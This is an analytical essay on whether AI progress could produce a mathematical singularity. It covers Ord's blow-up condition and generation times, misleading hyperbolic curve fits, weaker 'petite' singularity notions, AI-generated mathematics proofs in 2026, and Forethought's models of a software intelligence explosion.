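Growth eventually overtakes every exponential if f(A) stays positive and f(A)/A rises without limit, but it has an asymptote only if A reaches infinity in a finite time. The time A takes to rise by a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed, f(A), so the total time from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. Ord calls the requirement that this integral be finite the blow-up condition.

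The function A·log(A) passes the first test and fails the second. If A starts at 2 and grows at a rate of A·log(A) per year, it reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 27 quadrillion after four, but it never becomes infinite. This growth is doubly exponential, which means that the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Squaring the logarithm in the formula would make A become infinite in a finite time.

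Such a formula could describe AI research if each artificial researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, A, because they learn a little from one another. Total progress would then be proportional to A·log(A). Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. Kendiukhov also found that this form gives no singularity.

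Ord admits that the class is narrow as long as growth is continuous. A process would fall outside it on one side if ideas got slightly harder to find over time, and on the other if feedback were slightly stronger. He would have treated the class as a footnote if AI progress were continuous.

### Generation time

Each turn of the self-improvement loop takes time, because someone has to design a training method, train a model and put it to work before that model can help build the next. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough for engineers to treat the rise as smooth, but the steps in AI self-improvement may last months or years.

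If each turn of the feedback loop takes a fixed time, only finitely many turns fit before any date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on every date, no matter how fast the gains grow. The feedback f(A) = A², which gives a hyperbola in the continuous model, gives only doubly exponential growth when it acts in fixed steps.

Ord therefore tracks the generation time, the time that one full turn of the loop takes, separately from the gain per turn. His main theorem states that capability has a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Three cases illustrate this, all starting from a capability of 1 and a first generation of 12 months.

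In case (a), each generation doubles capability and takes 20 per cent less time than the last. The generations last 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, and so on, for a total of 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so capability has a vertical asymptote at month 60.

In case (b), every generation takes 12 months, but the gain doubles each time, from 2x to 4x to 8x and so on. The time per doubling of capability falls from 12 months to six, then four, then three, and approaches zero. Growth is faster than exponential, but there is still no vertical asymptote, since only one generation fits into each year.

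Case (c) is the same as (a) except that no generation can take less than one month. The twelfth generation lasts just over a month, and the thirteenth would last 0.8 months without this minimum. The minimum therefore takes effect after 12 doublings, near the end of month 56, when capability is 4,096. From then on capability doubles every month, which is exponential growth, but at a rate of 4,096-fold a year.

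| Month | (a) No floor | (b) Fixed generations, rising gains | (c) One-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 36 | 16 | 64 | 16 |
| 48 | 128 | 1,024 | 128 |
| 60 | infinite | 32,768 | 65,536 |
| 72 | none | about 2.1 million | about 268 million |

Case (b), which has no asymptote, is ahead of (a) for most of the five years, until (a) overtakes it around month 55. Doubling times shrink in both, so an observer could not tell from that alone which one had an asymptote. Both also bend upwards on a logarithmic chart, where exponential growth makes a straight line, although Kendiukhov suggests that such a bend can signal an approaching singularity.

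Ord concludes that in a loop with real steps, growth is by default faster than exponential but has no asymptote. An asymptote requires generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. If the nth time is instead 1/n^1.01, the sum is finite.

His theorem is correct, but it sorts processes by what happens at infinity, which can be a poor guide to what happens sooner. Ord gives two extreme examples. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2^A. This process has no asymptote, but if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four turns, just over two months in. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to capability. This process has an asymptote after about 101 months, but its first million turns would take about 13 months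 and add only 14 units, so the first process would seem more explosive to anyone living through both.

### Why every real case is finite

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a capability to become infinite in practice. He thinks they expect the model to stop matching reality before the asymptote. The model can still be useful over the range where it holds. Kendiukhov agrees that physics rules out infinite machine intelligence, and treats the asymptote as a mathematical way to represent an abrupt change of regime.

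One kind of limit is a ceiling on capability, near which the growth curve bends into an S shape and levels off. The limits of physics may be very high, but Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an explosion well below them. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack information that people seldom write down. The first self-improving systems might also have flaws that their successors inherit.

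A high ceiling on intelligence hardly affects the date. In the earlier example with e = 0.5, suppose intelligence cannot exceed a million times its starting level. The hyperbola reaches that level less than a day before its asymptote at two years. If the equation held until then, the asymptote would be a very good estimate of when growth ended, even though intelligence remained finite.

A floor on generation time takes effect much earlier. In case (c), growth leaves the hyperbolic path at a capability of 4,096, whatever the ceiling is. Ord finds this limit particularly likely. Some loops may take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around itself, but he expects gains from such a loop to run out quickly if the underlying model doesn't change. A better method for a model's main training run takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print today's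 most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten all these times, but each probably has some minimum.

He sketches a plausible path that combines both limits. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times stop falling, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off. In this account, the period of faster-than-exponential growth could look hyperbolic for a while without leading to a vertical asymptote.

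Ord stresses at the end of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that none of this makes rapid progress safe. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### Infinity on one scale and not on another

The choice of scale affects a curve's general shape more than it affects whether the curve has an asymptote. Exponential growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale, such as chess ratings. But if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too, so the curve has an asymptote on both scales.

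A singularity can disappear when progress is measured differently. Suppose a system's error rate falls from 4 per cent to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 25 to 33, 50, 100 and then infinity. Tasks per failure has a singularity, but the error rate just reaches zero, which means the system has stopped making mistakes on a certain set of tasks. Ord calls this kind of singularity a coordinate singularity, a term borrowed from physics.

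He gives the same warning about the time horizon, a widely used measure published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A system that never failed at the sort of computer work in METR's tests would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be bad at learning on the job or at original thought.

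This weakens Kendiukhov's claim that a strong singularity brings every other kind with it because a quantity growing to infinity must pass any threshold, including the human level. The claim is true if the quantity measures everything people mean by intelligence. On a narrower measure, such as software efficiency, a strong singularity could happen without the weak one. Even with unlimited computing power, current AI systems might not learn to do well at tasks whose answers can't be graded automatically.

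### What a fitted curve cannot prove

Whether growth blows up depends on how f(A) behaves all the way to infinity, but measurements cover only a finite range. Ord concludes that measurements can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is under way unless the form of the function is already known. Finding that r is above 1 over some range is still limited evidence for an explosion. If growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months continued in the same pattern, growth would be faster than exponential but would never reach a vertical asymptote.

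A famous fit to world population shows how far a good match to past data can mislead. In 1960 the Austrian-American scientist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 population estimates covering about 2,000 years:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero on Friday, 13 November 2026, and the paper, published in *Science*, has "Doomsday" and that date in its title. In the opening equation, this corresponds to an e of about 1, so the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. The authors expected this because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can find more ways to support further growth.

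The fit to earlier centuries was close. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, used a slightly simpler version, 215 billion divided by (2027 − year), and found that it accounts for 99.6 per cent of the variation in population estimates from 1000 to 1970. The table compares both formulas with approximate actual populations, in billions.

| Year | Actual population | 1960 formula | Korotayev's version |
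|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 26.6 | 30.7 |

The original formula overestimated world population by about 13 per cent in 2000, and its estimate for 2020 was more than three times the actual figure. The world's population reached eight billion in November 2022, and the doomsday date has since passed without incident. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

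Accounts differ on when the trend broke. IBTimes UK says that population began to fall behind the curve around 1993, whereas Korotayev dates the departure from hyperbolic growth to the early 1970s. The table explains most of the disagreement. The 1960 formula underestimated population in the 1970s and 1980s, so growth had been slowing for about two decades before total population dropped below the curve. During those decades the formula still seemed to perform well, and IBTimes UK reports that it beat many professional projections.

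Korotayev interprets such a date as the end of a trend. He found the same pattern in two lists of milestones in the history of life and technology, one of which Kurzweil had used. Kurzweil had called the pattern exponential, but Korotayev found that the rate of milestones fits a hyperbola, with an asymptote in 2029 for Kurzweil's list and 2027 for the other. Each curve accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation. Korotayev expects the pace of change to slow after these dates, as population growth did, rather than rise a thousandfold.

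The close fits are weaker evidence than they look. If an author picks events with gaps proportional to how long ago they happened, the list will follow a hyperbola with its asymptote near the author's own time. Authors plausibly do this unintentionally, because they know recent history in finer detail. Korotayev has many criticisms of how the compilers chose and dated their milestones. Authors writing in the same decade could also pick events in this same way, which could account for the close agreement between two independent lists that impressed him.

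A more recent attempt used data on AI itself. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), a half-joking blog post, Pedersen fitted a hyperbola to five measures: scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test for language models), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the gaps between major model releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. He first looked for the single asymptote date that best fitted all five. The best date was always the latest one he allowed, because a hyperbola with a very distant asymptote is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data well.

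Pedersen then tested each measure separately, to see whether some finite date fitted better than both earlier and later ones. Only the count of papers had such a date, a Tuesday in 2034. When he removed that series, the combined date jumped back to the edge of his search range, while removing any of the others did not change it. He later corrected three of the MMLU scores, and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

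Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates, but the first half doesn't follow from his data. Test scores and the share of code can't rise above 100 per cent, so neither could show an asymptote however fast the machines improved. The code series also has only two data points, and a hyperbola with two adjustable numbers fits any two points perfectly. He plotted the amount of text per dollar on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth. A growing field can produce a curve like the one for papers for some years and then run out of researchers, much as population growth followed its hyperbola until birth rates fell.

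## What a smaller, "petite" singularity would be

Every real growth curve levels off somewhere, so anyone who predicts rapid self-improvement in AI has to say how far it will go, in which fields and for how long. The full singularity hypothesis sets very loose limits. As Thorstad states it, self-improving AI agents will soon exceed ordinary human intelligence by orders of magnitude. The phrase "petite singularity" has no settled definition, but it is a convenient name for related, weaker claims that AI progress will soon speed up but stay limited in size, field or duration.

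### Five ways to limit the claim

A petite singularity can bring a small total gain, stay within one field, happen slowly, or stop early. People can also stay in charge of the work. These limits affect Eden's three components differently.

| Limit | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller total gain | yes, for a while | weaker | no |
| One field only | in that field | in that field | at most a narrow form |
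| Slower pace | yes, over years or decades | mostly lost | yes |
| Early plateau | yes, until the plateau | possible | only if the plateau is high enough |
| People still directing the work | yes, up to a limit | weaker | possible |

As an example of a smaller total gain, suppose AI capability doubles every year, and AI researchers then quadruple the pace for two years before it falls back. Those two years bring eight doublings instead of two, so capability rises 256-fold instead of fourfold. Progress then continues at the old rate, from a level the old trend would have reached six years later. Getting six years of progress early would be a serious shock to many companies and governments, but it would be far less than the runaway growth Good described.

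In an early plateau, the loop starts as it would in a full explosion and then hits a limit such as the supply of chips. Ord's argument about measurement implies that nobody could tell the two apart before the loop reached that limit. The plateau could also be far above the human level, in which case the singularity would be petite only in how long it lasted.

Of the ways to limit a singularity, slowing it down gives up the least of the full version. In LessWrong's *intelligence explosion* entry, a soft takeoff differs from a hard one only in how quickly the process reaches its physical limits. It still ends in superintelligence, but people have more time to see it coming.

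If people keep directing the work, they become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. If they spend a fifth of a project's time choosing the problem and judging the results, AI can make the project at most five times faster by speeding up the rest. People who choose the aims can also foresee some of the outcomes, which makes the discontinuity weaker. Superintelligence is still possible under human direction, since Good's docile machine would be a superintelligence that takes instructions.

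A singularity limited to one field would depend heavily on the field. The best-studied case is an intelligence explosion confined to AI software, where each gain could help produce the next. In most other fields, gains lead to further gains only indirectly or not at all.

### Altman, Mollick and Critch

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published the blog essay "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025. He wrote that the takeoff had already started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, although life so far seemed much less strange than expected. Scientists were telling him that AI had made them two or three times more productive. He thought the most significant use of AI was to speed up AI research, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", as distinct from a system that rewrites its own code with no human help.

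In Altman's account the singularity happens bit by bit. Exponential progress looks vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back, but it is one smooth curve. This view, which is close to Kurzweil's, keeps acceleration and superintelligence but gives up most of the discontinuity. The change would therefore feel gentle, even though it would be as large as in Good's version.

Calling self-improvement "larval" assumes that it will develop into the full form, as a larva normally grows into an adult. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, which by Altman's standard was also a larval form of self-improvement. It helped sustain exponential growth in chips without setting off an intelligence explosion. Whether today's tools lead to one depends on how much of the work they do and whether that share keeps rising, and the essay offered little evidence on either.

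Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies technology, stretched the idea much further. In *Becoming strange in the Long Singularity*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing about six weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, he argued that we have been in some sort of technological singularity for at least a century. America's first steam railway opened in 1830, and by 1890 one in twelve men worked in rail transport. The moon landing came only 66 years after the first aeroplane flight.

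Mollick also saw evidence of a slowdown in recent decades. Of the 270 jobs in the 1950 census, technology had eliminated only one, elevator operator. He expected the pace to pick up again because AI was improving, by some estimates, tenfold a year, though he didn't say what the estimates measured. Growth at that rate means doubling more than six times as often as under Moore's law.

Mollick's version doesn't need superintelligence, and its only discontinuity is a loss of confidence in forecasts. For example, he did not think AI would replace radiologists within ten years, but he wasn't particularly confident about it. This seems a reasonable description of living through industrial change, but it is a very permissive definition, since it covers a century that includes several decades of slowing progress. He also wrote that the curve had steepened "as exponential curves do", but an exponential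 curve grows by the same percentage every year, so its shape doesn't distinguish the 2020s from other decades. If the tenfold figure is right, it would be a real change of pace.

In 2022, AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed a version based on what companies can do, rather than machines. He defined a "fully general tech company" as one that could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year of effort, if its board and chief executive chose to. A "tech company singularity" happens when a technology company becomes fully general in this sense. In 2021, Critch had predicted this would happen in 2030–2035, and in April 2022 he changed the range to 2027–2033.

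A company could reach Critch's threshold before anyone builds AGI, using a collection of narrower tools, or afterwards with the help of a safe AGI. People at the top would still make the decisions, which is central to the idea because Critch wanted a threshold where regulators, investors and the public could put pressure on somebody. Reaching it would involve acceleration, since no company today goes from having no presence in shipbuilding or vaccines to leading the world in a year. The discontinuity would be in economic power and would not require superintelligence.

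The definition has two weaknesses. A company qualifies even if it never uses its ability, perhaps to avoid regulators, so outsiders might not know that the threshold had been passed. The definition also doesn't rule out buying the current leader, which a rich enough company could do in many industries without AI.

### Mathematics as a test case

The one-field version now has an example to test it on. In late November 2026, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that the past week was very much how he had always imagined an AI singularity beginning. He hoped it would "merely" be a singularity for the corner of the world that works on hard maths problems.

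Test scores had risen quickly before that. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent.

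The two scores come from different versions of the problem set, because Epoch corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026. These corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5 per cent overall would have solved less than 9 per cent of the remaining problems.

A test with known answers can't show whether AI finds anything new, so the research results matter more. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors, so the number of established theorems among the 722 manuscripts may be smaller.

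People have examined one of the October results unusually closely. It concerns the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers grows with n. The textbook method takes about n³ steps, so its exponent is 3. The lowest known exponent had fallen to about 2.37 by 2024, and OpenAI's proof lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. Stefan Bauschard (2026) reports in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that independent mathematicians have since written up the argument and extended it to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

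The most famous of the November results, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, is also the most thoroughly checked. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean.

A day later, volunteers who maintain Lean and its library of formal mathematics, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. Several independently written programs then accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proven never to accept a false one.

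This leaves very little room for error, but it is not the same as understanding. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports Alpöge's view that the proof, if printed out, would be far too long for any human to check. He also admitted presenting it before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

The next result, on 23 November, concerned two ways of calculating a number from a grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast methods for large determinants, and in 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there are none for large permanents. Experts call this conjecture VP ≠ VNP and regard it as a warm-up for the more famous P ≠ NP. Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another within hours. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains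 that both proofs show the permanent of an n-by-n grid takes more steps than any fixed power of n, though the minimum they establish is well below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method.

Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. But NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that no human mathematician had checked it. The checkers confirm that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the paper claims, as the Lean community did for the Riemann Hypothesis. An error there seems unlikely, since two companies proved the same conjecture, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than for the Riemann Hypothesis.

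On 24 November OpenAI claimed that 9/4 is also the lowest possible exponent for matrix multiplication. The argument is by contradiction. If multiplication could be faster, circuits that check lists for repeated entries could be compressed below a size that mathematicians have already proved necessary.

The lower bound has so far been only partly checked. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), reported that the Lean version covers only circuits that never divide, whereas the paper allows division. Nobody had announced an independent review when that report appeared. Markus Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun puts the exponent at 2, which contradicts the lower bound.

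Other results are less settled. OpenAI said in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that mathematicians think the proof looks correct but have not fully vetted it. Google posted six papers in one day from a team of AI agents, and Bauschard notes that no outside expert had checked any of them.

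Aaronson now assumes that any proof released by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise. That is reasonable given their recent record, but the proofs still need to be verified, especially where the Lean proof is partial or missing.

### What survives in mathematics

The certified proof alone would make 2026 an extraordinary year, but it may not have been part of an acceleration. Bauschard's main evidence for an acceleration is that Anthropic announced a partial result on the Riemann Hypothesis in August and its mathematician had the full proof three months later. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because Anthropic said in August that it didn't expect the methods behind the partial result to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If Anthropic was right, the partial result was not partway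 to the proof, and the three months between them don't show how fast the research was progressing.

Aaronson gives a better example, from November, when a researcher used AI to help prove that quantum interactive proofs with only two messages are as powerful as those with three or more. Aaronson thinks that as recently as 2025 this would have been one of the year's top results in his field, but he had to remind himself that it had happened.

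There are also signs of a discontinuity, at least in the sense that experts could not foresee what was coming. Aaronson had never expected a lower bound above 2 on the matrix multiplication exponent to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Colleagues had often told him they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, which is wrong if OpenAI's bound holds.

How much people directed the work varies from case to case. Alpöge said he steered the research towards a promising approach, but Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* also quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Three computer scientists published a faster method for finding the lowest-weight network that connects a set of points. They credited AI with all the main ideas, and verified and simplified the argument themselves.

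OpenAI reportedly assigned 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution. One of those rivals, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, said that OpenAI reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge had been following. OpenAI denies wrongdoing in the dispute over credit. If Buckmaster is right about the route, people supplied a good part of the direction for the work. This is not superintelligence in Eden's sense, though systems that finish proofs their users can't yet follow are plausibly superhuman at some parts of the job.

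### Whether it has to speed up its own cause

The intelligence explosion school would count rapid progress in mathematics as a singularity only if it helped produce better AI. Bauschard thinks it does. He argues that AI is producing new knowledge, some of which goes into building better AI, and that the word "singularity" was always about this loop.

Matrix multiplication ought to be his strongest case, because it is the basic operation of modern AI. For grids 10,000 numbers wide, n³ is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion, a thousandfold difference. The actual saving could be much smaller, because an exponent leaves out constant factors, which can be enormous in algorithms of this kind. By the same arithmetic, the old record of 2.37 already implied a saving of more than 300-fold, yet nobody trains AI models with it. If OpenAI's lower bound holds, it also limits how far this approach could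 be improved.

OpenAI's new method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has a similar problem. It replaces a factor of log N in the number of steps with roughly its square root. For a signal with a million points, that factor falls from 20 to about 4.5. Even with equal constant factors, the method would be only four or five times faster. Root.cz notes that any practical use depends on how well it runs on real hardware. The Riemann Hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

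The rise comes mostly from outside mathematics, from the computing power, training methods and money of a few AI companies. If their models stopped improving, mathematicians could still extract new results from them for years, but those results would probably not get the models improving again. Aaronson compares the moment to Galileo first pointing a telescope at the stars. The comparison is apt, and it counts against calling this an intelligence explosion. Galileo found a lot quickly because he had a new instrument, but discoveries such as the moons of Jupiter didn't help anyone make better telescopes.

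Mathematics could also matter less directly, because the skills that produce proofs might also produce better AI research, even if the proofs themselves are useless for it. That depends on how far the skills carry over, and mathematics may be unusually favourable for training AI. A program can check a Lean proof, so developers can train a model on a huge number of graded attempts. Testing an idea for a better training method requires an experiment, which takes time and chips. A burst of progress in mathematics is therefore some evidence about AI research, but I would not expect AI research to advance as quickly.

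Vinge's event horizon school instead defines a singularity as the point after which people can no longer foresee what comes next. Mathematics in late 2026 comes closer to meeting that definition, even without a feedback loop. Mollick seems to have used the word in a similar way when he titled a 2024 post in One Useful Thing "Four Singularities for Research", since the plural can hardly refer to a single break in human history.

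### Whether the word is worth keeping

The obvious complaint about all these versions is that they use a dramatic word for ordinary fast progress. When Altman said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, Riemer and Peter (2026), two academics at the University of Sydney, replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that he was wrong. The reason, according to the university's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), is that AI can't yet learn while in use or make itself smarter.

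That is a fair objection to anyone who claims that the full loop is running. Someone who claims only a petite singularity may already accept it, but then has to explain why the term "rapid progress" isn't enough. If a century of railways and aeroplanes counts as a singularity, the word no longer distinguishes the present from most of modern history. People who sell AI also have an interest in describing their products as a gentle turning point for the species.

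A limited acceleration could still outpace the institutions that have to deal with it. Von Neumann's worry in 1955 was of this kind, and it did not involve thinking machines. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a related point about AI in *Import AI 458* (2026). He described many actors in many countries developing a powerful technology very quickly, while commercial and geopolitical rivalry distracts from the larger risks. His description does not require the technology to improve without limit.

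Mathematics already has a small example. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including the Riemann Hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. A solution must be published, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance. The institute has recognised one solution in the 25 years since it set up the prizes, and AI companies or their staff claimed two more within about two months. Two claims are weak evidence of a trend, but if new ones kept arriving every two months, the remaining four problems would all have claimed solutions by the summer of 2027. The institute could not consider a prize for the first of the two AI proofs until more than a year after that.

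Encryption is a more serious case. Much of the internet's security depends on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. In November, Google DeepMind's agents and outside cryptographers found more efficient ways to attack an old form of encryption that uses 1024-bit keys. Bauschard points out that this work does not threaten the 2048-bit keys that protect banking and web traffic. Aaronson is virtually certain that AI companies are holding back at least one major result that is relevant to encryption in current use, though he is much less sure what it is. No company has confirmed a fast factoring method. If one exists, banks and governments would have to replace their encryption quickly, even if AI never improved at anything else.

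## An intelligence explosion confined to AI software

An AI model that finds a better training algorithm can directly improve the next model, whereas finding a mathematical proof does little to improve AI. If AI systems took over the work of improving AI algorithms, progress could speed up even without new chips. A software intelligence explosion is an intelligence explosion driven by better algorithms alone, with the stock of computer chips roughly fixed. "Software" here means everything about an AI system except the hardware, including its training data and the programs that let a model use tools.

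Most of the modelling comes from Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sorts explosions by how much of the supply chain AI takes over. In a software explosion, AI improves only algorithms and data. In an AI-technology explosion, it also designs better chips, and in a full-stack explosion it also builds them, along with the factories and power supply they need. The wider explosions can grow further but depend on slower physical work. Davidson's earlier model, the subject of *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, ranked AI systems by the computing power needed to train them. His 2025 papers hold the chips fixed to isolate the progress that better algorithms could produce. Real companies would probably keep buying chips, which would add to that progress.

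### How the loop works

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, starts from the point where AI can do every task in AI research. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips a company used for training can then run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated that this number was probably in the hundreds of thousands for the models of early 2025, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. The first automated researchers might still be slow. If each copy needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, ten million copies would match only a few thousand experts.

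These copies think of improvements, test them on the company's chips, and keep the ones that work. A more efficient algorithm lets the company run more copies on the same chips, or train a more capable model with the same computing power. Either way, more research effort goes into the next round.

Improvements also get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate the two opposing effects with a toy model in which each AI researcher writes one paper a month and the first two papers double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers instead of one. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and efficiency would become infinite after eight months. The dividing line is where each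 doubling needs twice as many papers as the last. This corresponds to r = 1, where r is the returns to research derived earlier from Jones's equation.

Software could still improve dramatically in a fizzle. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, it would improve about 30-fold in 300 days before slowing further. Eth and Davidson think AI now improves by roughly that much in a year, including the gains from new chips. The 30-fold improvement would also start from systems that could already do all AI research.

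### Estimating r

Anyone can estimate r before AI does the research, by comparing how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the human research effort behind them has grown. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, mostly from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
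| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The computer vision estimate has the best data, but it still ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is a very rough estimate that divides a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by about 7 per cent annual growth in American programming jobs and computing degrees. None of the rows covers language models, although preliminary work at Epoch suggested that r was at least as high for them as for vision. After allowing for improvements that these figures miss, Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between 1 and 4, then lowered the range to 0.5–2 for the case where hardware stays fixed.

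Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from the vision estimate of 1.4 and adjusted it in five steps:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger machines on which new kinds of algorithm become useful | 1.7 |
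| Easy improvements run out before AI takes over | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the chance that r exceeds 1 at about 60 per cent.

The cut in r from 4 to 3 looks small, because computing power and labour each contribute half of the research input in Davidson and Houlden's own equations. If computing power for experiments grew at least as fast as the number of researchers, labour accounts for at most half of past progress, and r should fall from 4 to 2 or lower. The remaining steps would then bring it to about 0.8, so software progress would slow after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers can't do more such experiments than before. A summary posted with *The software intelligence explosion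 debate needs experiments* describes a larger correction, in which computing power supplies two-thirds of the input. Holding computing power fixed then cuts the returns to about a third, which puts them below 1.

### The initial jump and the ceiling

The outcome in Davidson and Houlden's model also depends on how much research speeds up when AI takes it over, and on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit.

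To estimate the initial jump, Davidson and Houlden imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The extra copies duplicate one another's work and have to share the chips, so they speed up progress only 2.8-fold. Faster thinking involves less duplication and adds another factor of 5.5, for a total of about 15. Surveys of AI researchers gave estimates from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI tools would already have found some of the easy improvements.

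Their estimate of the ceiling is much more speculative. They suppose that the first fully automated AI researcher takes 10²⁸ arithmetic operations to train, whereas a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴. This suggests that training could become roughly 10,000 times more efficient before it matched a person, and they allow for anything from a hundredfold to a millionfold. They argue that AI could then learn more efficiently than the brain, because the brain sees little data for its size, spends much of its time on things irrelevant to the job, and can't copy what it has learned directly into another brain. Multiplying their guesses for these gains gives another 4 to 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but they lower the top of that range to 10 in case some gains overlap.

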